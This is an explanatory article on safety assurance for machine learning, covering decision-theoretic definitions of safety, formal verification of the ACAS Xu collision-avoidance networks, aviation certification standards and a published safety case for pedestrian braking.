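# Safety assurance of machine learning in physical systems and data products: a decision-science view

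## How decision theory defines safety for machine learning

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Developers gather cases with known answers, such as scans with a diagnosis or street scenes with pedestrians marked, and a training algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs come close to those answers. The adjusted function is the model. Models help steer cars, rank patients and loan applicants, and choose what people see online.

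Safety assurance means justifying trust in a system whose errors may hurt people, using evidence that others can check. Engineers have long done this for bridges, boilers and aircraft. A learned component makes it harder because inspectors have no full specification of what the model should do in every situation, and because a model that does well on the developer's examples may do badly on new patients or streets. The deployer, the organization that puts the system into use and answers for it, has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on what "safe" means.

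Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers one precise definition of safety. In *Safety and decision-making*, a doctoral thesis at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Möller (2006) argued that safety must include reducing uncertainty as well as risk. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, used the distinction between risk and uncertainty to explain 24 working principles from the safety engineering literature. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, first applied the definition to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) extended the argument to physical systems such as cars and surgical robots in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, which appeared in a journal version in 2017.

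### Harm, risk and epistemic uncertainty

On this definition, making a system safer means reducing the risk of harmful outcomes and also reducing the epistemic uncertainty about them.

A harm is an unwanted outcome whose severity for people exceeds some threshold. A wrong film recommendation, the example in Varshney's talk *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same*, falls below it. Society sets the threshold inconsistently. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft. People also disagree about which kinds of damage count as harm. *Risk of What* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure to widen AI safety beyond physical harm to include the ways AI systems reinforce systemic harms. These judgments matter because Varshney and Alemzadeh ask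 for uncertainty to be reduced only for outcomes above the threshold. For outcomes below it, they ask only that the average severity be low.

Risk is the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of the word, but in many technical fields the expected value is the standard one. Computing it requires knowing the probabilities.

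Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that people could in principle obtain, including knowledge of the probabilities. Before a fair die is thrown, only the probability of each result is known. If the die may be unfair, those probabilities are also unknown, but they can be estimated from enough throws. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, observes that clear cases of known probability are rare outside textbook examples with dice, coins and roulette wheels. An engineer who uses a failure rate of one in a million has chosen to treat that number as known.

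Hansson uses the example of a ship to argue that uncertainty should count separately, even when the expected cost is low. A builder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable boat. According to the probabilistic analysis, sinking is so unlikely that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars per life saved, and the same money would clearly save more people elsewhere. Hansson holds that a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the outcome would then be disastrous. The historical precedent is the Titanic, whose builders divided the hull into sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and provided lifeboats for about half of the people on board. More lifeboats were not worth the money on the builders' own figures, but they would have protected people if those figures were wrong.

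### What training minimizes

In the usual notation, X stands for the input to a model (a patient's measurements, say), Y for the correct answer and h for the model, so that h(x) is the output for input x. A loss function L compares output with answer and returns a number for the size of the error. The squared difference, (h(x) − y)², is a common choice. The risk of the model is its expected loss:

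R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

Here f(x, y) is the probability density of meeting input x together with answer y. Nobody has access to f. Developers have a training set of m examples, from (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), and can compute the average loss on those, which is the empirical risk:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Empirical risk minimization means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. If the examples are independent draws from f, the empirical risk converges to the true risk as m grows, and under suitable conditions it does so for all candidate models at once. With few examples, a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the sample, so developers restrict or penalize model complexity, an approach called structural risk minimization.

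R(h) is risk as the safety definition uses the term only if L measures harm to people and f describes the conditions of use. Varshney acknowledges that the approach captures the risk part of safety and has long been successful. His objections concern these two conditions and what an average leaves out even when both are met.

### Why a low average loss does not establish safety

The training examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the model meets in use, a problem called distribution shift. Statistical corrections exist, but they require some knowledge of the distributions involved, which the deployer may not have. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an IBM project to predict which employees would resign within six months. A few of the predictive inputs reflected contracts that required staff to stay for a fixed period after an acquisition. The pattern was real in the records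 but would not hold for later employees. In a test on held-back records from the same years, using the pattern would have improved the model's score. External validation, which means testing on data from places or periods not used in development, is more likely to expose such a pattern.

Even examples from the right distribution leave large parts of the input space empty, because some combinations of features are rare. In those parts, the model's output depends entirely on its inductive bias, the built-in tendency of its mathematical form toward shapes such as straight lines or smooth curves. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of an employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, in a data set with no similar employees. Such cases are so rare that the average loss stays low whether the model gets them right or wrong.

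An average error rate also means little to the people affected by a model unless the model is used on many of them. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 2 patients in 100, and a small clinic uses it on ten. The chance of at least one error is about 18 percent, and a single error gives the clinic an error rate of 10 percent, five times the true rate. This can happen even if no better model exists. For a model used on only a handful of patients, Varshney cares more about the maximum test error than the average.

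The last gap is in the loss function, which usually measures how far the output is from the correct answer and ignores the consequences of the error. If a pedestrian is 10 metres from a car, estimates of 8 and 12 metres have the same squared error, 4, but the second may delay braking. Varshney gives the example of a spam filter, where losing an urgent message from one's boss counts as much in training as losing a trivial one. A loss function that reflected harm to people would also have to depend on the input x, and somebody would have to decide whose harm to count, since a lender and an applicant would judge the harm of the same loan refusal differently.

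These points rest on argument, and neither 2016 paper measures how often models with a low average loss cause harm for these reasons. The argument is enough to show that a low average loss does not guarantee safety, because each gap allows a system to be dangerous even when its average loss is low. Determining how large the gaps are for a particular model requires evidence about that model and its setting.

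### A choice between two models

A missing probability can determine which of two models is safer. In an example with invented numbers, a deployer can use model A or model B. In familiar conditions, like those in the training data, A causes 1 unit of harm per use and B causes 2. In unfamiliar conditions, A causes 9 and B causes 3.

If the deployer knows that familiar conditions have probability 0.95, the expected cost of A is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.40, and that of B is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.05. A is the better choice on expected cost.

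Minimax regret is a rule for someone who cannot assign probabilities to the conditions. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, credits it to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951 and explains how it works. An option's regret in a given condition is the amount by which its result falls short of the best result any option could have achieved there. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across all conditions is smallest. In familiar conditions the lowest cost is 1, so A has regret 0 and B has regret 1. In unfamiliar conditions the lowest cost is 3, so A has regret 6 and B has regret 0.

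| Model | Cost, familiar | Cost, unfamiliar | Expected cost (familiar = 0.95) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 1.40 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.05 | 1 |

Minimax regret favours B, whereas expected cost favours A as long as unfamiliar conditions make up less than one use in seven, or about 14 percent. A deployer with good records that show 5 percent has a sound reason to choose A. If the 5 percent is a guess that could as easily have been 20, the expected-cost calculation gives little support for A, and B starts to look sensible because it offers protection at little extra expected cost.

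The minimax regret rule also has defects. Gray notes in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance* that the ranking of two options can change when a third is added. Suppose one model has losses of 1 and 5 in the two conditions, and another has losses of 4 and 3. The rule favors the first model because its largest regret is 2, compared with 3 for the second. If a third model has losses of 8 and 0, the largest regrets of the first two become 5 and 3. The rule now favors the second model, even though the third has a largest regret of 7 and would not be chosen itself.

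Savage preferred minimax regret to plain minimax, which judges each option only by its worst possible loss. In a passage reproduced in lecture slides from the research centre cemmap, he called plain minimax "ultra-pessimistic" and wrote that it can lead people to act as if they were ignorant, however much relevant experiment they have done. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, reports that Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw. This would be awkward for a discipline that exists to gather evidence. Minimax regret is probably more useful as a check on how much a choice depends on an unreliable probability estimate than as a standing policy.

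### The Bayesian objection

Many decision theorists would reject the second half of the example. In Bayesian decision theory, a rational agent assigns every statement a probability, which expresses a degree of belief and does not require a long record of frequencies. The deployer therefore always has some probability for unfamiliar conditions and should use it. On this view, there is no distinction between risk and uncertainty, and safety means only low risk.

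In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign probabilities, even vague ones, and calls all rules for choosing without them terrible. In his counterexample, someone offers you a million pounds unless a discarded plastic bag in a park contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials in green ink, in which case you owe a penny. Under the rule of picking the option with the best worst case, you should refuse. Under minimax regret you should accept, since refusing risks a regret of a million pounds and accepting risks a regret of a penny. But Schwarz also makes a more general argument, citing a proof by Johan Gustafsson that five plausible conditions on choice without probabilities cannot all hold together. One of the five is the condition Gray's point concerns, that adding a new option should not change the ranking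 of the old ones.

Another of the five requires that splitting one state of the world into two change nothing. A rule that goes back to Laplace, which gives every state equal probability, violates this requirement. With two states, familiar and unfamiliar, the rule gives model A an expected cost of 5 and model B an expected cost of 2.5. If the familiar conditions are instead listed as seven separate kinds of weather, A has the lower expected cost, at 2 against 2.125, even though the world is the same.

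The main reply is that people cannot keep a probability for everything. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, allows that a being with unlimited cognitive powers might, but people turn most of their uncertainty into provisional beliefs, which they reopen when the stakes rise. Someone who has checked a revolver, for example, will say he knows it is empty but still refuse to let anyone point it at his head and pull the trigger. On Hansson's account, engineers similarly question some parts of a design and treat the rest as reliable for the time being. A theory of safety for people who reason this way needs to account for the doubts they have set aside.

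A Bayesian can answer that the expected-cost calculation should include doubts about the analysis itself. If the analysis of the unsinkable ship is given a 1 percent chance of being badly wrong, lifeboats may be worth buying on expected cost alone. This helps to a degree, but the 1 percent isn't based on any record of failures, and a second engineer could just as honestly say 0.01 percent and decide against lifeboats. Hansson adds that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. A sincere guess may be all there is for a private decision, but in assurance the deployer has to justify the number to regulators and to the people who bear the danger, and they have no reason to share the guess.

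Varshney and Alemzadeh mention the dispute and keep the distinction without arguing for it at length. In practice the two camps differ less than they seem to. Schwarz accepts vague probabilities, and if a deployer knows only that unfamiliar conditions make up between 2 and 20 percent of uses, neither camp's theory settles the choice between A and B. Both camps would advise collecting data until the range is entirely above or below 14 percent.

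### Three classes of application

This matters more for some systems than for others. Varshney first divided applications into two types: those that support consequential decisions about people's lives, and those that operate at large scale with low consequences. He and Alemzadeh later used three classes.

In cyber-physical systems, such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and the smart grid, software senses and acts on the physical world. Accidents in these systems hurt people immediately. There are too many possible outcomes for anyone to list, let alone judge how bad each would be, and any training set covers only a small fraction of them.

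Decision-support tools help people make important decisions about others, for instance on parole, medical treatment or credit. The outcomes are few, often just yes or no, and it is usually clear which are bad. Uncertainty arises because the people in the training data may not resemble the people being judged, and because a tool may make only a few predictions. Varshney and Alemzadeh call this class of application "decision sciences", which can be confusing because the definition of safety, which applies to every class, comes from decision theory.

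Data products are automated information services such as advertising systems, recommendation feeds and spam filters. Their developers can train on billions of data points, compare versions on large groups of users and average over millions of clicks, so little epistemic uncertainty remains about average performance. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count errors in these products as safety issues because they consider any serious harm delayed and hypothetical.

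The severity of errors and uncertainty about them are separate matters, and Varshney saw no prior reason for them to go together. But he found that the applications with the gravest errors were also the ones where least was known, though he drew on a handful of examples rather than a survey. An application's class therefore gives a deployer only a rough indication of how bad an error can be and how well its probability is known in a particular use.

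### Four strategies from engineering

Möller and Hansson sort their 24 principles into four categories, and Varshney found a counterpart in machine learning for each.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard rather than controlling it, as when an airship is filled with helium instead of flammable hydrogen. For learned models, the suggested equivalents are to leave out inputs with no causal link to the outcome and to insist on models that people can read. The IBM team's model consisted of decision rules, and the team discovered the pattern about the acquired company by reading them. Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude after-the-fact explanations of opaque models, since such an explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions. They concede that readable models may score lower on standard accuracy measures but maintain that safety still improves, though they don't measure the tradeoff. The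 airship analogy is a little loose, because removing the hydrogen removes the danger, whereas a readable model only gives a careful person the chance to find it.

Safety reserves add strength beyond the expected need. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the maximum load that engineers expect. According to Hansson, such factors cover heavier loads and weaker materials than foreseen, as well as imperfect theory, unknown failure mechanisms and human error, and the last three are hard to express as probabilities. In machine learning, let θ stand for whatever the developers do not know about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) for the risk of model h under θ, and R*(θ) for the lowest risk achievable if θ were known. A robust training method looks for the h that minimizes the largest value, over all θ, of either the difference R(h, θ) − R*(θ) or the ratio R(h, θ) / R*(θ). The difference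 version is minimax regret. In the example with two models, the largest ratio is 3 for A and 2 for B, so B is also preferable under the ratio version. Both versions protect only against the values of θ included in the analysis.

A safe-fail system remains safe when it stops doing its job, like a fuse, or a train that halts when the driver lets go of the handle. In machine learning, the equivalent is the reject option, where the model returns no prediction and a person takes over the case. The usual trigger is closeness to the decision boundary, the line that separates one answer from the other. This makes sense where training examples are dense, because the boundary runs where the two groups overlap. In a region with no training examples, inductive bias determines where the boundary falls, so a case can lie far from it and look certain even though no data supports the answer. Varshney therefore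 recommends always sending rare combinations of features to a person. A runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the model in use, automates part of this by triggering a fallback when an input or output looks unreliable. Where decisions take milliseconds, a person can't step in, and the fallback has to be something like a controlled stop.

Procedural safeguards, such as audits, training and posted warnings, lie outside the system's core function. Varshney's main example for machine learning is open data. Publishing source code lets outsiders look for hazards, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data as much as on its code, so an auditor needs both.

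Combining the strategies helps only to the extent that they fail independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion, but a single fire or a repeated maintenance mistake could disable all of them. The same concern applies to a runtime monitor trained on the same data as the model it checks.

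### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting includes the operating domain, which is the range of conditions the makers intend the system for, such as places, weather, speeds or patients. The argument breaks the overall claim into narrower ones (the training data resemble the conditions of use, the monitor catches inputs unlike the training data, the fallback works in time) and attaches evidence to each. Test scores, monitors and audits support a claim only when an argument connects them to it. Under the decision-theoretic definition, a safety case has to support an estimate of the expected harm and also give reasons for trusting that estimate. In practice, those reasons have often been weak. Leong (2018), in *Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety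 Assessment*, concluded that existing assessments of safety-critical systems tend to ignore unknown uncertainties, and that the people responsible rarely keep good track even of the known ones over a system's life. Writing the argument down does not fix this, but it lets critics identify the steps that lack support.

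## Formal proof for an aircraft collision-avoidance network

A mathematical proof is the strongest evidence for a claim in a safety case. Unlike a test, which checks a model on some inputs, a proof covers every input in a stated region, including those absent from the training and test data. The long-standing example for learned components is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

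### From a lookup table to 45 small networks

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the system works. Seven numbers define an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: its distance, the direction to it, its heading relative to one's own, the two speeds, the seconds left until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed; a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second; and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. It issues the advisory with the best score and has one second to compute the next.

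The developers computed the scores in advance with dynamic programming, a method for optimizing sequences of decisions, and stored them in a table. After they thinned it by a factor of 180, the table still held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Older avionics computers need a table smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table, which cut the storage to 2.4 megabytes.

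The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a network with a small average error can still rank them wrongly. With ordinary squared error as the loss function, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. The team then penalized errors more heavily when they pushed the scores towards a different ranking, and the figure rose to between 90 and 94 percent.

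The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. To recover the speed, the team trained a separate small network for each combination of nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost and five previous advisories. Each of the resulting 45 networks has five inputs, and only one network has to run for a given state.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.451 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table. The first set of 45 networks was clearly worse, at 1.846. These simulations support the claim that the final networks do about as well as the table on average. They cannot rule out a wrong advisory somewhere between the simulated points, and detecting very rare failures would take far more trials than anyone can run.

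### How a verifier covers a whole region

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of an early prototype of the 45 networks. Each prototype network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum, z, of the values from the previous layer, then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z). The unit therefore either passes z on unchanged or outputs zero, and both cases are linear.

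If the case for each unit were fixed, the network would be a linear function, which standard algorithms could check quickly. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

A property specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for every input in that region. The verifier searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input whose output violates the condition. The property holds if the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

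A toy network adapted from Katz and colleagues shows the procedure. It has one input x, two hidden units that output max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output y that is their sum. Suppose the property is that y is at most 1 for every x from −1 to 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their separate maximums gives an upper bound of 2 on y, which is too loose to prove the property. The verifier therefore splits the first unit into its two cases. If x is zero or more, the first unit outputs x. The second unit's input is then never positive, so it outputs 0 and doesn't need its own split. This gives y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1, so the property holds. If the property were instead that y is at most 0.8, the first case would contain counterexamples such as x = 0.9, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

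Reluplex applies this idea to 300 units and puts off splitting as long as possible. It uses two variables for each unit, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and adjusts a trial solution until all the linear equations and bounds hold. The trial solution may break some ReLU relations along the way, and Reluplex repairs these one at a time. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times.

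Reluplex also tightens the bounds on each variable throughout the search. When the bounds show that a unit's input cannot change sign, Reluplex fixes that unit's case without a split. When two bounds contradict each other, it prunes the branch, and if the contradiction stems from a much earlier split, it undoes all the later ones at once. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 percent of the units was enough to fix all the others.

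Newer tools rely more on bounds. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked a tool called α,β-CROWN first among 13 entrants. It computes a linear function that lies below the network's output everywhere in the region. If the lowest value of that function meets the condition, the property holds. Otherwise the tool splits the region, or a ReLU, and computes tighter bounds for each part. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of subregions at once on a graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the tool attaches an adjustable multiplier, β, to each ReLU split. This builds the split into the bound, so the tool doesn't have to solve a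 separate linear program for every branch.

### One property in numbers

Property 3 in the Reluplex study requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Katz and colleagues translated this into a region of inputs:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, which is within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead
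- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second
- intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second

In these networks the lowest score is the best, so an input in this region violates the property if its "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any of the other four. Reluplex showed that no such input exists for any of the 42 networks to which the property applies. The proofs took 28,156 seconds in total, or about 11 minutes per network, with about 1,240 splits each.

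The study's ten properties gave mixed results:

| Property, abridged | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
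| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | not given |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
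| 9. Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

Property 7, which was neither proved nor disproved, covers the full range of all five inputs. The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

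Verifiers have since become much faster. The 2026 competition used 186 problems built from these networks and properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Some of the counterexamples are no cause for concern, because the competition checks properties 2 to 4 on every network, including those for which Katz and colleagues never meant them to hold.

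### Choosing what to prove

When a proof takes this little effort, deciding which properties are worth proving is harder than proving them. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may keep recommending a turn even when the intruder is far away. The verifier had correctly reported violations of a requirement that was itself wrong. The team may well have been right to accept the behaviour, but it decided this after seeing the result. If developers drop a requirement whenever a network fails it, almost any network will eventually pass, so a safety case should justify each change to the requirements on grounds independent of the failure.

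A property can also hold and still offer little protection. In the region for property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn begun at that point would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. A network could output "clear of conflict" until the intruder was 1,801 feet away and still satisfy property 3. The formula is also narrower than its description in words. Angles run from −π to π, so requiring a relative heading of at least 3.10 covers intruders whose course deviates slightly to one side of head-on but not to the other. The region makes up about one part in 40 million of the full range of the five inputs. That fraction understates the region's importance, since head-on encounters matter more than most, but it shows how much lies outside a single proof.

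A specification that required the network to match the lookup table exactly would have rejected a network that performed better than the table in simulation. The first single network that Julian and colleagues trained chose a different advisory from the table in 2 percent of the table's states, but had fewer near-collisions (1.272 per 10,000 encounters, against 1.546 for the table). The table gives scores only at separate points, and the network's smooth interpolation between them sometimes works better.

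### From the network's output to the aircraft's path

The proofs apply to the network's inputs, which may differ from the true state of the encounter. If a sensor reports an intruder at 2,000 feet when the true distance is 1,700, property 3 does not apply.

One way to deal with sensor error is to prove local robustness, which means that the advisory stays the same when every input changes by up to a small amount δ. Katz and colleagues tested this at five points in one network. At one point, the advisory could change with a δ of 0.05 but not with 0.025. At another, it was stable with a δ of 0.1, though that proof took four hours. These results are useful when engineers know the largest possible sensor error, but they hold only around the points tested.

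The way ACAS Xu handles sensor error complicates the proofs. According to Julian and colleagues, a filter converts the readings into several weighted possible states, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest weighted average score. Property 3 can fail under this averaging even when every possible state lies inside its region. Suppose two states are equally likely. In one, "clear of conflict" scores 5, strong left 0 and strong right 20. In the other, the scores are 5, 20 and 0. The weak turns score above 5 in both. "Clear of conflict" is not the best option in either state, but the average scores are 5, 10 and 10, so the system would output it. A property such as "strong right is always best" does carry over to the average, because an option with the lowest score in every state also has the lowest average. The final design also adjusts the scores after the network has run, to stop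 alerts from ending too early. A proof about the advisory the aircraft receives would have to include the filter, the averaging and this adjustment as well as the network.

Avoiding a collision also depends on the sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move in response, which none of the ten properties covers. Another group had already analysed a table-based ACAS X controller to find regions from which no collision can occur, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two methods in future work.

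Verification tools can now analyze some controllers together with the vehicles they control. The 2026 competition included 12 problems from control tasks with two to six state variables. The aim was to prove that a system that starts in a safe set of states stays in it. Three tools settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. These proofs rely on a mathematical model of how the vehicle moves, and someone has to test that model against the real vehicle. For two aircraft, the proofs would also need an assumption about what the intruder does.

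### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds to a fixed number of digits. Exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, so Reluplex used floating point. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks raise confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

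The problem persists in newer tools. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organizers ran every counterexample on one fixed software version and required its input to lie exactly inside the region. If the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still scored, but the organizers did not treat the counterexample as refuting another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since their reference software also rounds. An aircraft's computer might round differently from that software.

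Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample in the main part of the competition. The winner did so once, and a tool called Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, according to its developer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A deployer can't inspect millions of steps inside such programs, so a better safeguard would be for the verifier to write out a proof that a much simpler program could check. Katz and colleagues listed this among their next steps in 2017, and researchers have since built some versions, but the competition organizers still describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

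### Why camera images are harder

ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can express "the intruder is within 1,800 feet" as a limit on one input. By contrast, no set of limits on pixel values can define which images contain a pedestrian, and nobody has a written specification of what a perception system should detect.

Splitting input ranges also becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. If a verifier halves the range of each of five inputs, it has 32 smaller regions to check. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range gives 2³⁰⁷² regions. Tools can split ReLU units instead. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one tool, PyRAT, that splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks. But large image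 networks have many more units than ACAS Xu, so this search can also take too long.

For images, researchers mostly prove local robustness, which means that changing each pixel of one photograph by up to a set amount never alters its label. On two image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, the best tool in 2026 settled 160 of 200 such problems within 100 seconds each. The benchmark's creators had removed the easiest cases. Accuracy is also a problem. One network, trained to make proofs easier, classified 57 percent of small test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 35 percent both correct and robust to pixel changes of up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Another benchmark covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, with shifts as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

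α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the 2026 competition. However, the participants choose these problems, and many involve small networks. One image network had 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The proposers cut vision transformers, a common modern design, down to two or three layers to make them manageable. These smaller networks were only about 60 percent accurate on a standard ten-class test.

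One benchmark brings physical quantities back by using a second network to generate road images from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that control the surroundings. The property to verify is that the distance estimated from the image matches the distance used to generate it. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems and found violations in 12. A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so developers would still need road data to show that those images resemble what a camera sees.

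### What aviation authorities ask for

Conventional avionics standards call for developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. In a trained network, thousands of weights jointly produce the behaviour, so no line of code implements a requirement such as "do not output 'clear of conflict' when an intruder is ahead". SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examines whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and outlines what a new one would need.

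A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been writing that standard since 2019. The standard will be called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, and it covers the development and certification of aeronautical products that use machine learning. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from the same month give June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), but it is unconfirmed whether the standard has since been published. EUROCAE has also scheduled supporting information for June 2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

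The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting rules for AI in aviation. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The agency published it on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) was still presenting NPA 2025-07 alongside a proposed third issue of its guidance, the AI Concept Paper.

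EASA demands much more than proofs about a network. The agency calls its approach human-centred and risk-based, and applies it over a system's whole life. An earlier, 283-page version of its guidance sets objectives for reducing the remaining safety risk and covers the developer's organization and the competence of its staff.

Formal verification could still supply part of the evidence. In 2023 EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for learned components. Collins contributed a problem set to the competition, based on networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. One kind of requirement is that the estimate moves in the expected direction when the readings shift. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 problems in the set within the time limit, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other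 17.

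## A published safety case for automatic pedestrian braking

Formal verification works poorly on camera images, so the developers of a pedestrian detector have to rely mostly on tests and explain in a safety case why those tests are enough. Few complete safety cases of this kind are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a research demonstrator of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. The team, from a research institute, a university and several engineering firms in Sweden, also published the source code and 185 gigabytes of images. They built SMIRK for a driving simulator and warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

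### Why learned perception resists assurance

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces much of the difficulty to the way developers specify a learned component. Engineers write down what each component of ordinary software must do, but they specify a learned component through training examples, which never cover every possible input.

Because training minimizes average error, it tends to give up accuracy in rare cases for a small gain on common ones. The model can also learn accidental patterns, as when a system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

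An obvious safeguard is a detector for unfamiliar input. The National Academies recommend one for each learned component, plus another that checks whether the system is still inside its operating domain. But these detectors also make errors. A network learns only the features that its training task requires, so if a new kind of object differs from the known ones in a way that never varied in training, the detector may miss the difference. Developers can estimate how often this happens by testing on unfamiliar objects they held back, but the estimate assumes that those objects resemble the ones the system will encounter later, which nobody can check before deployment.

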